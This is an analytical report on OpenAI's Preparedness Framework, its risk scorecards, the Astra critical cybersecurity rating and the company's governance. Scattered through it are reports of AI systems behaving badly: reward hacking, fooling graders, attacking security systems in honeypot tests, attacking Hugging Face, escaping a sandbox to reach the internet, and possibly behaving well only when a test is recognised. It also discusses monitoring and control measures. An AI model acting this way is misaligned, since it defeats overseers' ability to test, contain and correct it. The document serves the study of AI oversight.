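- In cybersecurity, people in a hacking contest use a version of ChatGPT that can run commands on a practice machine. Their scores are less than X percent higher with this help.
- For CBRN, biologists with doctorates write instructions for producing a dangerous agent. They do no better with a search engine and GPT than with a search engine alone.
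- For persuasion, the model's articles change readers' minds on a political issue significantly more often than human-written articles do (X percent against Y percent), and safeguards remove the difference.
- In model autonomy, the model can buy extra server space more than X percent of the time if it has extensive scaffolding, but it fails once safeguards are in place.

OpenAI printed the letters X and Y where the percentages would go. Even with the numbers filled in, somebody would still have to turn each percentage into a level. For example, the medium level for cybersecurity mentions saving time. If the hackers using ChatGPT scored 20 percent higher in a contest, the testers would need a rule, which OpenAI did not provide, for relating higher scores to time saved.

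The framework also did not explain how to combine several tests in the same category. The sample scorecard has four tests for cybersecurity and nine entries for persuasion. If a model did alarmingly well on one and poorly on the others, the testers could base the level on the most alarming result, the average or their general impression. OpenAI had settled this question only between categories, where the highest score counts. In practice, the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge the evidence as a whole. That may be unavoidable in a young science, but two careful groups could assign different levels to the same results.

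The "unknown unknowns" row is stranger because OpenAI defined no levels for it and listed no sample tests, since nobody can test a model for a danger they haven't thought of. A low score could only mean that the search had not yet found anything. The post-mitigation score makes even less sense, because nobody can test safeguards against an unidentified risk. Readers might also take "low" for a measurement and be falsely reassured. OpenAI left the row out of the scorecards it later published.

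Stein-Perlman welcomed the direction of the beta because he thought it was good for a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, tie its decisions to the results in advance and make those commitments in public. But he noticed that OpenAI said it was adopting the framework that day, although all the tests were illustrative and it had not launched the scorecard. It wasn't clear to him what the company was doing at that point. He also wanted a firmer commitment to outside testing of unreleased models.

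A day later he took back most of his praise, though for a different reason. On a second look, he thought the thresholds for high and critical risk were so high that a system might kill everyone without reaching critical in any category. He still preferred the beta framework to having no such policy.

His complaint about outside testing was fair. OpenAI had promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard tests by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. But the Safety Advisory Group would decide how often, unless OpenAI's leadership or board asked for an audit. The beta's example scenarios add a condition, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

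### The biology study of January 2024

OpenAI published its first substantial test under the framework on 31 January 2024, six weeks after the beta. It recruited 100 people: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4.

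Every participant then worked alone on five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, designed the tasks around unrelated agents and processes so that nobody would learn how to carry out a whole attack. Its experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

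| Average gain from GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier, and innovation scores were low with and without it. The gain in completeness may be partly due to how the answers were written, because language models tend to write long answers while people often leave out details they have found.

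None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers make this correction because some differences will appear by chance if they compare enough things. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference GPT-4 made to total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison, because no correction would have been needed.

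The study was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. Each comparison was between groups of about 25 people. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference, the smallest difference such a comparison can reliably detect is about:

(1.64 + 0.84) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

A standard deviation measures how much people's scores normally vary. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 combinations of measure, task and group, the figure rises to about 1.1 standard deviations. A model could give attackers a useful advantage well below that size and still be judged to have no significant effect.

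This is a serious problem for the sample scorecard because several of its low ratings rest on the model making no significant difference, a result that is easier to get with a smaller test. OpenAI noted in its write-up that standard statistics mostly guard against false positives, while in tests for catastrophic risk a false negative could do far more harm. One remedy would be to choose total accuracy as the main measure in advance and recruit enough people to detect the smallest gain worth worrying about.

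But nobody knew how large that gain was. OpenAI tried using an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as the threshold for concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that choosing a threshold for "meaningful" risk was an unsolved problem. The same problem arises in the beta when turning percentages into risk levels, and OpenAI did not use the study to give GPT-4 a level.

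The design also falls short of the beta's procedure, which called for the same test on two versions of a model. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students used the ordinary version, and OpenAI observed that they spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The students' smaller gain could therefore be due to their lack of training, the refusals, or both.

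The study didn't test the most important combination, which is people with only basic training using a model that doesn't refuse. The high level for CBRN is partly about helping such people, so measuring it before mitigation requires that test. OpenAI had good security reasons for letting only vetted experts use the research version, under supervision and on a secure site, but this means the study can't show how much an unrestricted GPT-4 would have helped a beginner.

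OpenAI listed other limits of the study. Participants had at most five hours, used GPT-4 without browsing or other tools, and could not work in groups. The students were older and better educated than OpenAI had planned, with a median age of 25. Most importantly, the tasks measured access to information, not the ability to make anything. OpenAI had found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it expected, so it thought laboratory access and practical expertise were more likely to be the real obstacles.

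In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned that OpenAI's conclusion of "at most a mild uplift" might overstate its results. "At most" does seem too strong, because in a study this small the true effect could be larger than the one measured, or there could be no effect at all. OpenAI's longer discussion is more careful and describes the experts' results as a sign that GPT-4 may improve their access to information.

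### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI's first big chance to use the framework on a new model was GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. Three people familiar with the events spoke anonymously. One said that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, when no one yet knew whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process."

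A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. He said a week was enough to complete them, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

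The team had at least prepared. In April its representative agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before launch, the team held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

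Both sides agree that the testing took a week and was done under pressure, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. That depends on what the tests were for. The staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and if it failed, OpenAI could have released the fallback version on the same date. In that situation, a week may well be enough to confirm an expected result.

A short testing period is poorly suited to finding the worst known case, which may require testers to fine-tune special versions of the model and try many approaches. It also gives the Safety Advisory Group too little time to question the evidence properly. Because OpenAI had no buffer like Anthropic's, more depended on testing the final model well. With one, it could have done most of the work on an earlier version and checked the final one only for surprises.

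When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it announced only that the model did not score above medium in any category, a claim outsiders could not check until August. In a safety update on 21 May, shortly after the launch, the company repeated its medium limit for releases. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their internal policies.

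### The first published scorecards

The *GPT-4o System Card*, which OpenAI published on 8 August 2024, gives the risk levels that the Safety Advisory Group recommended for the model before mitigation. They were borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three categories, which made the overall level medium.

The results for cybersecurity and autonomy suggest that testing for longer than a week would probably not have changed the decision. In cybersecurity, GPT-4o attempted 172 hacking challenges with ten tries at each. It solved 19 percent of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1 percent at professional level. In autonomy, it completed none of the replication tasks in 100 trials, though it managed some of the individual steps. The automatic grader wrongly passed a few attempts, but people who checked them found that the model had not done the real task. This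 is a good reason to have people check the results, which takes time.

For biological threats, OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse. This fixed the main flaw in the January study, which had not given novices a model without safeguards. GPT-4o also scored 69 percent on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI rated the category low but did not explain why 69 percent was low or what score would have been medium.

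Persuasion came closest to having a clear rule. OpenAI set its thresholds before running the tests, which prevents testers from moving them after seeing the results, but it did not publish them in the card. In the text tests, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI decided this just crossed into medium.

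OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice low risk for persuasion. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, the model's audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human clips on people's opinions, and its conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human conversations. The grade is debatable because the beta framework required only "comparable" persuasiveness for medium, and 78 percent of a human's effect could reasonably count as comparable.

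The voice study included a second survey one week later, so it can't have fitted into a single week of testing. OpenAI had also held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features at the May launch. The August card combines work from different stages and doesn't show exactly which results the Safety Advisory Group had in May.

Outside groups also tested GPT-4o, but only after OpenAI had released the text version, too late to affect that release. METR, formerly ARC Evals, ran 86 tasks and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities a model would need to act on its own. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming (gaming its overseers to achieve a goal). These were useful second opinions, but neither group audited OpenAI's own tests.

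The next models scored higher:

| Category | GPT-4o, August 2024 | o1, December 2024 | o3-mini, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Medium |

The o1 models work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had already rated the preview version, o1-preview, medium for CBRN in September 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI chose this rating because the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one. OpenAI gave the full o1 the same rating in December, again because it could help experts with such planning.

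OpenAI had also seen o1-preview reward hack on its cybersecurity tasks, but did not see the full o1 do so. The illustrative scorecard from a year earlier listed an imagined success rate of zero for reward hacking.

For nuclear and radiological threats, OpenAI had nine specialists question a version of o1 that it had never trained to refuse and kept only for worst-case testing. It first taught them what the four CBRN levels meant, presumably so that they could relate their findings to a level. This avoids the problem of converting percentages, but the rating then depends on the specialists' judgement, and other experts might have disagreed.

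According to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI used a nearly final version of o1, not the released model, for the preparedness tests and the outside red teaming. It judged that the results still applied because the later changes mainly improved how o1 followed instructions and formatted its answers. That is probably right, and the beta framework required new tests only for non-trivial changes. But OpenAI itself decided which changes were trivial, and better instruction-following could plausibly help a model with long tasks.

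By January 2025, three of the four categories had reached medium, the highest level allowed for release. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives these ratings for the version without safeguards, as the GPT-4o card does for its own ratings. The published scorecards show one level per category instead of the two columns in the 2023 template.

The second column was not really needed, because a model at medium without safeguards already meets the rule for release, and safeguards should only lower the score. So in scoring these models, OpenAI never had to determine whether safeguards could bring a high-risk model down to medium and keep it there under attack, which is the hardest question in the procedure.

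### From scorecards to Capabilities Reports

When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it renamed the scorecard a Capabilities Report and added a Safeguards Report. The Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed one of the two remaining thresholds, high or critical. The Safeguards Report covers how OpenAI designed the safeguards and checked that they work. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and judges how much risk is left.

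After this change, the framework no longer mixed capability and risk on one scale, as the beta had. A model that can help a novice make a weapon now stays rated high however well OpenAI guards it, and OpenAI has to justify releasing it by showing that the safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI also changed how it tests. Advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so a testing schedule tied to doublings of compute could miss improvements. To keep up, it had built a growing set of automated tests, and it would still use experts for slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things. Automated tests would also reduce the need to have paid evaluators in several cities waiting for a model. But OpenAI would still need to keep people involved, as shown by the GPT-4o attempts that fooled the grader.

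OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first under the new rules. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached high in any of the three tracked categories. Readers had to work out how close the models had come from the individual test results.

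## The rules on security, deployment and further development

OpenAI tied its risk scores to decisions through three rules, which it called safety baselines. Each rule applied to a model's highest score in any category. Let P be the highest level before mitigation and Q the highest level after it. As OpenAI set them out in the beta, the rules were:

- Security: if P is high or critical, OpenAI will have hardened its security against exfiltration by the time the model reaches high.
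- Deployment: OpenAI can deploy a model only if Q is medium or low.
- Further development: OpenAI can develop a model further only if Q is high or below.

If a model's pre-mitigation risk is critical, the development rule also requires OpenAI to have "dependable evidence" that the model is aligned well enough not to start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

AI Lab Watch later called this the "one extremely frustrating sentence" on alignment in the beta. The frustration is understandable, because the risk levels mostly measure what a model can do, while this demand concerns what it tends to do without being asked, and OpenAI named no test for that. The demand also applies only at the critical level. OpenAI had rated no model critical when the models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the demand would not have covered them even if the beta had still been in force.

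The security rule also lacks detail. OpenAI wrote that hardening "might require" limiting access to a short list of named people, adding strict approvals, or running the model only in restricted environments. It set no minimum standard, and the Security team would both build the controls and assess them. The rule does not mention partners, although Microsoft also held the weights of OpenAI's models in 2023.

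### A constructed example

The table shows how the rules apply to a hypothetical model that scores high in cybersecurity and medium in the other three categories. In this example, OpenAI trains the model to refuse hacking requests, adds filters and tests it again. The table covers both the case where those measures work and the case where they fail.

| Constructed example | Before mitigation | If mitigation works | If mitigation fails |
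|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity level | High | Medium | High |
| Level in each other category | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Highest level | High | Medium | High |
| Must OpenAI harden its security? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can OpenAI deploy this version? | No | Yes | No |
| Can OpenAI develop it further? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does OpenAI need the alignment evidence? | No | No | No |

Lowering the three medium scores would not allow release, because only the cybersecurity score prevents it. OpenAI must still secure the model even if the mitigation works, since someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. If the mitigation fails, OpenAI can still make the model more capable.

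Now suppose more training would raise the model's cybersecurity score to critical. By the time the model reaches that level, OpenAI must have the alignment evidence and mitigations that bring the score back to high. To release the model, OpenAI would have to bring the score down two levels, to medium.

The deployment rule seems to apply after release too, because OpenAI wrote that it would not "continue with deployment" of a model above the limit. If users learned to bypass the model's refusals a month after launch and its score returned to high, OpenAI would have to fix the model or withdraw it. The beta gives no deadline.

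A footnote defines deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so OpenAI's staff could use the model in the last column every day without breaking the deployment rule.

### Forecasts, exemptions and trusted users

Each rule also covered a level that OpenAI was "forecasted to reach". This is sensible for security, which takes a long time to build. But protections only had to be in place by the time the model reached the level, so a forecast was mostly a signal to start preparing. The beta doesn't specify how likely or how soon reaching the level must be for a rule to apply, so it's unclear whether a 10 percent chance of reaching critical within a year would count.

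OpenAI's example of a model forecast to reach critical cybersecurity risk was stricter than the rule. In the example, OpenAI does not continue training the model until it has mitigations that would keep the risk at the high level. However, OpenAI would be checking those mitigations on a model that was not yet critical, and refusals that hold in a weaker model may fail in a stronger one.

The development rule had an exemption for "safety-enhancing development". Some exemption was unavoidable, because OpenAI can't teach a dangerous model to refuse requests without training it. But much training improves safety and capability together. A model that follows instructions more closely is easier to control and also more useful, including to a criminal who gets hold of it. OpenAI itself would decide whether its work counted as safety-enhancing. It also wrote that it would continue capability work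 only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. It isn't clear whether that was an extra condition or a looser substitute for the score.

OpenAI counted restricting a release to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, which makes sense as a precaution. For example, a model that finds flaws in web browsers is much less dangerous if only browser makers can use it, and they could fix the flaws. But OpenAI did not define a trusted party or limit how many there could be, and a trusted company can have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. The rule would work better if OpenAI had said what it would check before trusting a party.

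### The copy that OpenAI keeps

Refusals and filters protect the public when people use a model through OpenAI's service, but they offer little protection from copies inside the company, which researchers can run without them. The most dangerous version of a model might be one that OpenAI fine-tuned for misuse as a test and never meant to release.

This is a serious problem for the development rule, but it matters little for the deployment rule, which covers only the public version. While a critical model is in development, the main dangers are that an outsider steals it, an insider misuses it, or the model acts on its own. Containment measures such as restricted access and isolated computers help against all three.

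But the post-mitigation level came from repeating the capability tests, and better security does not change a model's score on a hacking test. Under a literal reading of the rules, OpenAI could have met the development rule by making the model refuse harmful requests, even though a thief would remove those refusals, and it would have received no credit for better security. The one clear exception was self-exfiltration, where the score depended partly on the security around the model.

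### Whether the rules bound OpenAI

The beta was voluntary, and OpenAI could amend it through its own internal procedure. OpenAI did not promise a waiting period or public notice before a change took effect, and it did not rule out changing a threshold while testing a model against it. If a valuable model scored "high", the company could add safeguards, wait, or change the definition of "high".

Mowshowitz recognized in 2023 that the framework relied on OpenAI "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics", but he was still very happy that it existed.

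A public promise puts some pressure on a company even if nobody can enforce it, because employees can cite it in arguments with their managers and journalists can compare it with what the company does. OpenAI's promise to deploy nothing above "medium" was especially easy to check against a published score. Publishing the framework also made later changes to it visible. The main limit was that OpenAI produced the scores itself, so outsiders could check whether it had followed its rule more easily than whether it had graded the model correctly.

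The deployment limit is not known to have stopped OpenAI from releasing any model while the beta was in force. The models OpenAI scored up to January 2025 reached medium at most. In its February 2025 update for the Paris summit, OpenAI restated the limits on deployment and development, prefacing them with the word "currently", and it replaced them two months later. It is not known whether the company would have withheld a finished model because it scored high.

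The law now covers some of what these rules address, but the rest is still voluntary. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework included internal practices that went beyond what the law required.

### The revision of April 2025

The second version of the framework still tied OpenAI's duties to a model's level, but it changed what OpenAI had to show before deploying the model or developing it further.

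| | Beta, December 2023 | Revision, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Hardening from high, with no fixed standard | A list of required controls from high |
| Deployment | Highest level after mitigation must be medium or below | Safeguards on a high model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Highest level after mitigation must be high or below | OpenAI halts at critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
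| Models acting on their own | Evidence of alignment at critical | Safeguards from high for cybersecurity models in large-scale internal use |
| Less careful rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its requirements, with conditions |
| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommended minimum | A lower priority than continuous red teaming |

Goldman and Kahn wrote in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions. That is accurate, but the two policies differ less than it suggests, because the beta also let OpenAI release a model that was high risk before mitigation if safeguards lowered its score to medium. The bigger change was in how OpenAI would decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

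OpenAI now called its old method of repeating capability tests on the model with safeguards in place "flawed". A model may refuse every question in a test and still comply with an attacker who tries something the testers did not. Under the new method, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how effective they must be and how to measure that. This is a clear improvement, partly because limited access and monitoring now count as safeguards.

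The drawback is that OpenAI set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". In the announcement, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing risk, but the beta had not used that phrase, so there was no earlier requirement to compare them with. AI Lab Watch thought the new structure was more sensible but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the passages on safeguards generally left out how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. OpenAI partly made up for this by promising to publish its test results and its reasons for each major deployment.

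The security appendix is much more concrete than the 2023 text. For models rated high, it calls for limiting access to people whose jobs require it, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call at all hours, and regular outside audits. It still doesn't state how capable a thief these controls should stop, so readers can't judge whether they are enough.

OpenAI also extended the framework to important AI agents that it used only internally, and to existing models if it planned to release their weights or let customers fine-tune them. This closed part of the gap left by the beta's definition of deployment.

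A new clause allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area if another developer released a high or critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

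There is a reasonable argument for letting OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival releases a model with weaker ones. If anybody can already download a model that helps people build weapons, strict limits on a second model prevent less harm. The conditions are also better than none. But a promise to stay above the least careful competitor sets no fixed minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on an invented scale and a rival releases a model at 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5, and later to 3 if the rival dropped to 2. The requirement about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself.

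A less noticeable provision also takes other developers' models into account. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore affect an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the special clause or making the public acknowledgement that clause requires.

### GPT-6 Astra and the first critical rating

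OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached critical capability. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

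The 2025 rule required OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. Whether OpenAI followed this rule is debatable. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation was running under the new requirements, while much other work remained paused. If those requirements were the critical standard, OpenAI had specified one and stopped the work that didn't meet it. But the framework's appendix described security controls only for the high level, and OpenAI had not published the expected update, so outsiders had to piece together the standard from blog posts.

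OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. *Path to Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, and during that test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying computer. These results are much closer to real attacks than the quizzes and practice contests in the 2023 scorecard.

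OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. In tests designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI added classifiers to detect dangerous requests and monitoring to identify dangerous users.

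An invented figure shows why the monitoring matters. If the classifiers stopped 90 percent of what the refusals missed, and the two failed independently, the share of requests that succeeded would be:

0.085 × 0.10 = 0.0085, or 0.85 percent

At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 57 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers might do better, because they can look for wording that defeats both layers. The system is much safer if OpenAI notices the attempts and closes the account after the first few.

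OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It built "honeypots", tests in which a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. The beta framework had required this kind of evidence in 2023 but had not described it.

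Finding no misbehavior is encouraging but hard to interpret. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean tests, the rate could still be about 3 percent, which would be far too high for a model that performs millions of tasks. A capable model might also behave well because it recognizes the test.

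OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the most capable OpenAI had ever broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers received the strongest cybersecurity capabilities. This refined the beta's idea of trusted parties, since OpenAI could restrict one dangerous ability and sell the rest of the model widely.

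The beta might still have allowed the release. OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards lowered Astra's score from critical to medium, which in cybersecurity roughly means a tool that speeds up professional hackers. The public version might have passed, but there is no way to tell because OpenAI no longer produces that score.

### Training pauses and the unfinished rewrite

By then OpenAI had decided that the framework needed more than another adjustment. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation in a research environment, but the framework had always been most detailed about what OpenAI must do before a release. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing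 text, parts of which dated from 2023, including one of the two ways a model could be rated critical in cybersecurity.

In the same post, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. Safety and alignment work was due to move to the more secure systems first. The beta's exemption for safety-enhancing development had allowed something similar.

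OpenAI also began monitoring training and testing that it had not monitored before. Detectors now watch the internal activity of its more capable models when they use tools, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. If a model seems to have breached a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Accepting that expense shows that OpenAI is taking practical steps, although a model that can hack could do a lot in 30 minutes.

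The new controls did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI discloses a model's loss-of-control scare* (2026, in Chinese). OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

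OpenAI described the resulting arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

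These rules handle internal use far better than the beta did, and the pauses are the best evidence so far that OpenAI will accept delays for safety. However, the company chose most of the details as it went along, and designing a pause after an accident is different from setting a limit beforehand. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework.

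Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were by then proposing limits for the whole industry. Companies would agree on how far AI systems could exceed human abilities, and each would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a set threshold, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence* (2026, in Greek). OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones, and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause.

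The proposal would rely mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures that OpenAI published for its own models, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

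## The Safety Advisory Group and the chain of decision

OpenAI's limits on deployment and development could work only if someone scored each model honestly and someone with authority acted on the score. OpenAI divided this work among the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board of directors, but only leadership and the board could stop a model.

In the beta, OpenAI defined "leadership" as one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Altman was chief executive in December 2023.

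### From the monthly report to the board

A case normally began with the Preparedness team's monthly report, which covered the latest scores, forecasts of how they might change, and any protective measures the team suggested. The team sent it to the SAG, leadership and the board, so directors did not have to ask for it or rely on Altman to pass it on.

The SAG then assessed the evidence. Its Chair sent the case to leadership with a draft of possible next steps and the reasons for them, and copied in the board and the Preparedness team. The next steps might include changing one score or speeding up security work. OpenAI wanted the group to recommend measures that were as targeted and non-disruptive as possible without compromising safety. It described pausing deployment or development as a "last resort" that could be necessary.

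Leadership made the final decision and oversaw any safeguards that followed. The board could review the decision and demand further information. "Where necessary", it could reverse the decision, order a different course, or both.

OpenAI's leadership could release a model without the directors' approval, but the directors could overrule its decision. KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* is right in the sense that nobody in the company could overrule the directors. The joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, by contrast, had to approve some releases before they went ahead.

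OpenAI also set no waiting period between leadership making a decision and carrying it out. If Altman approved a launch for the next morning, the board might not have been able to reverse it until the public already had the model. A late reversal might be good enough for a chatbot on OpenAI's own servers, which the company can switch off, but not if someone had already used the model to design a weapon.

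A less obvious weakness is that leadership had the final decision on a model's risk rating as well as on what followed from it. OpenAI listed "approving a change to the Scorecard" among the next steps that the Chair could put to leadership. The rule against deploying a high-risk model would therefore not restrain a chief executive who disagreed that the model was high risk. The board could overrule him, but it would have to choose between his view of the evidence and that of the specialists.

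### Appointments and the "filibuster" clause

Leadership appointed the SAG's members and Chair in consultation with the board, a practice OpenAI said was common for important roles. Consultation is a weaker check than required board approval. Membership rotated every year, but leadership could reappoint people to preserve experience. OpenAI expected the Chair's role to rotate too but set no term for it. It did not specify the group's size or a quorum for its meetings.

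The Chair made any final decisions for the group and could therefore send up a recommendation that most members opposed. OpenAI did not require the Chair to include those members' objections.

Leadership could also make decisions without the SAG. OpenAI stated this "for the avoidance of doubt" and added that the SAG could not "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out its review. The clause makes sense because if a model started causing harm, the chief executive should be able to shut it down without waiting for a committee.

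But OpenAI did not limit the clause to emergencies or to decisions that increased safety, so Altman could also have approved a launch without the group. A narrower clause would have let leadership stop a model without the group's advice but required that advice before a release. Leadership could still have acted quickly where speed was needed, though this would occasionally have delayed a launch.

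### Who could start a fast track, a drill or an audit

OpenAI added several measures for emergencies and for checking its own work:

| Measure | Who could start it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | The Preparedness team, by asking the SAG | Urgent review of a report, while the Chair and leadership coordinated any immediate response |
| Safety drill | The SAG, with one a year as the recommended minimum | Practice for a fast-moving emergency |
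| Third-party audit | The SAG, which set the schedule, or leadership or the board on request | Outsiders reproducing test results or reviewing the methods |
| Change in how often reports came | The SAG Chair, leadership or the board | More or fewer reports than one a month |

The drills were meant to build "muscle memory", so that staff would know their default response before a crisis. OpenAI also wanted to stress-test that response against "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI was unusually candid for a company document in implying that commercial pressure might lead people to react badly.

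OpenAI wrote that decisions on audits and drills would follow the standard process, in which the Chair makes a recommendation, leadership decides and the board can reverse the decision. So the SAG could call for a drill or schedule an audit, but leadership apparently could refuse. The Preparedness team, whose tests the auditors would examine, could not bring them in on its own.

The board and employees would be able to see reports, decisions and audit trails, with redactions where OpenAI had restricted access to research. This gave staff some informal power, because they might learn that Altman had rejected a recommendation and object, unless the relevant passage was redacted. OpenAI did not say who would decide what to redact.

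### The first scenario, high risk in persuasion

The Beta Preparedness Framework ends with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model is high risk for persuasion before mitigation.

| What happens | Who acts | Could they stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The monthly report raises the score and includes the test evidence | Preparedness team | No |
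| The Chair accepts the evidence, and the group agrees on safeguards to bring the score down to medium | SAG | No, it can only recommend |
| The score and the plan get final approval | Leadership | Yes |
| The directors receive the documents and do not overrule the decision | Board | Yes |
| Further tests put the score after mitigation at medium, and an audit confirms it | Preparedness team and outside auditor | No, though leadership or the board could act on a bad result |

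OpenAI would also have to protect the weights from the people most likely to want them, in this case probably including foreign disinformation groups. The model does not get permission to launch until after the audit.

The model in this case has finished training and is not yet on sale, so a slow review costs OpenAI money but keeps the public safe. An argument over the evidence would have the same effect if leadership waited for it to end.

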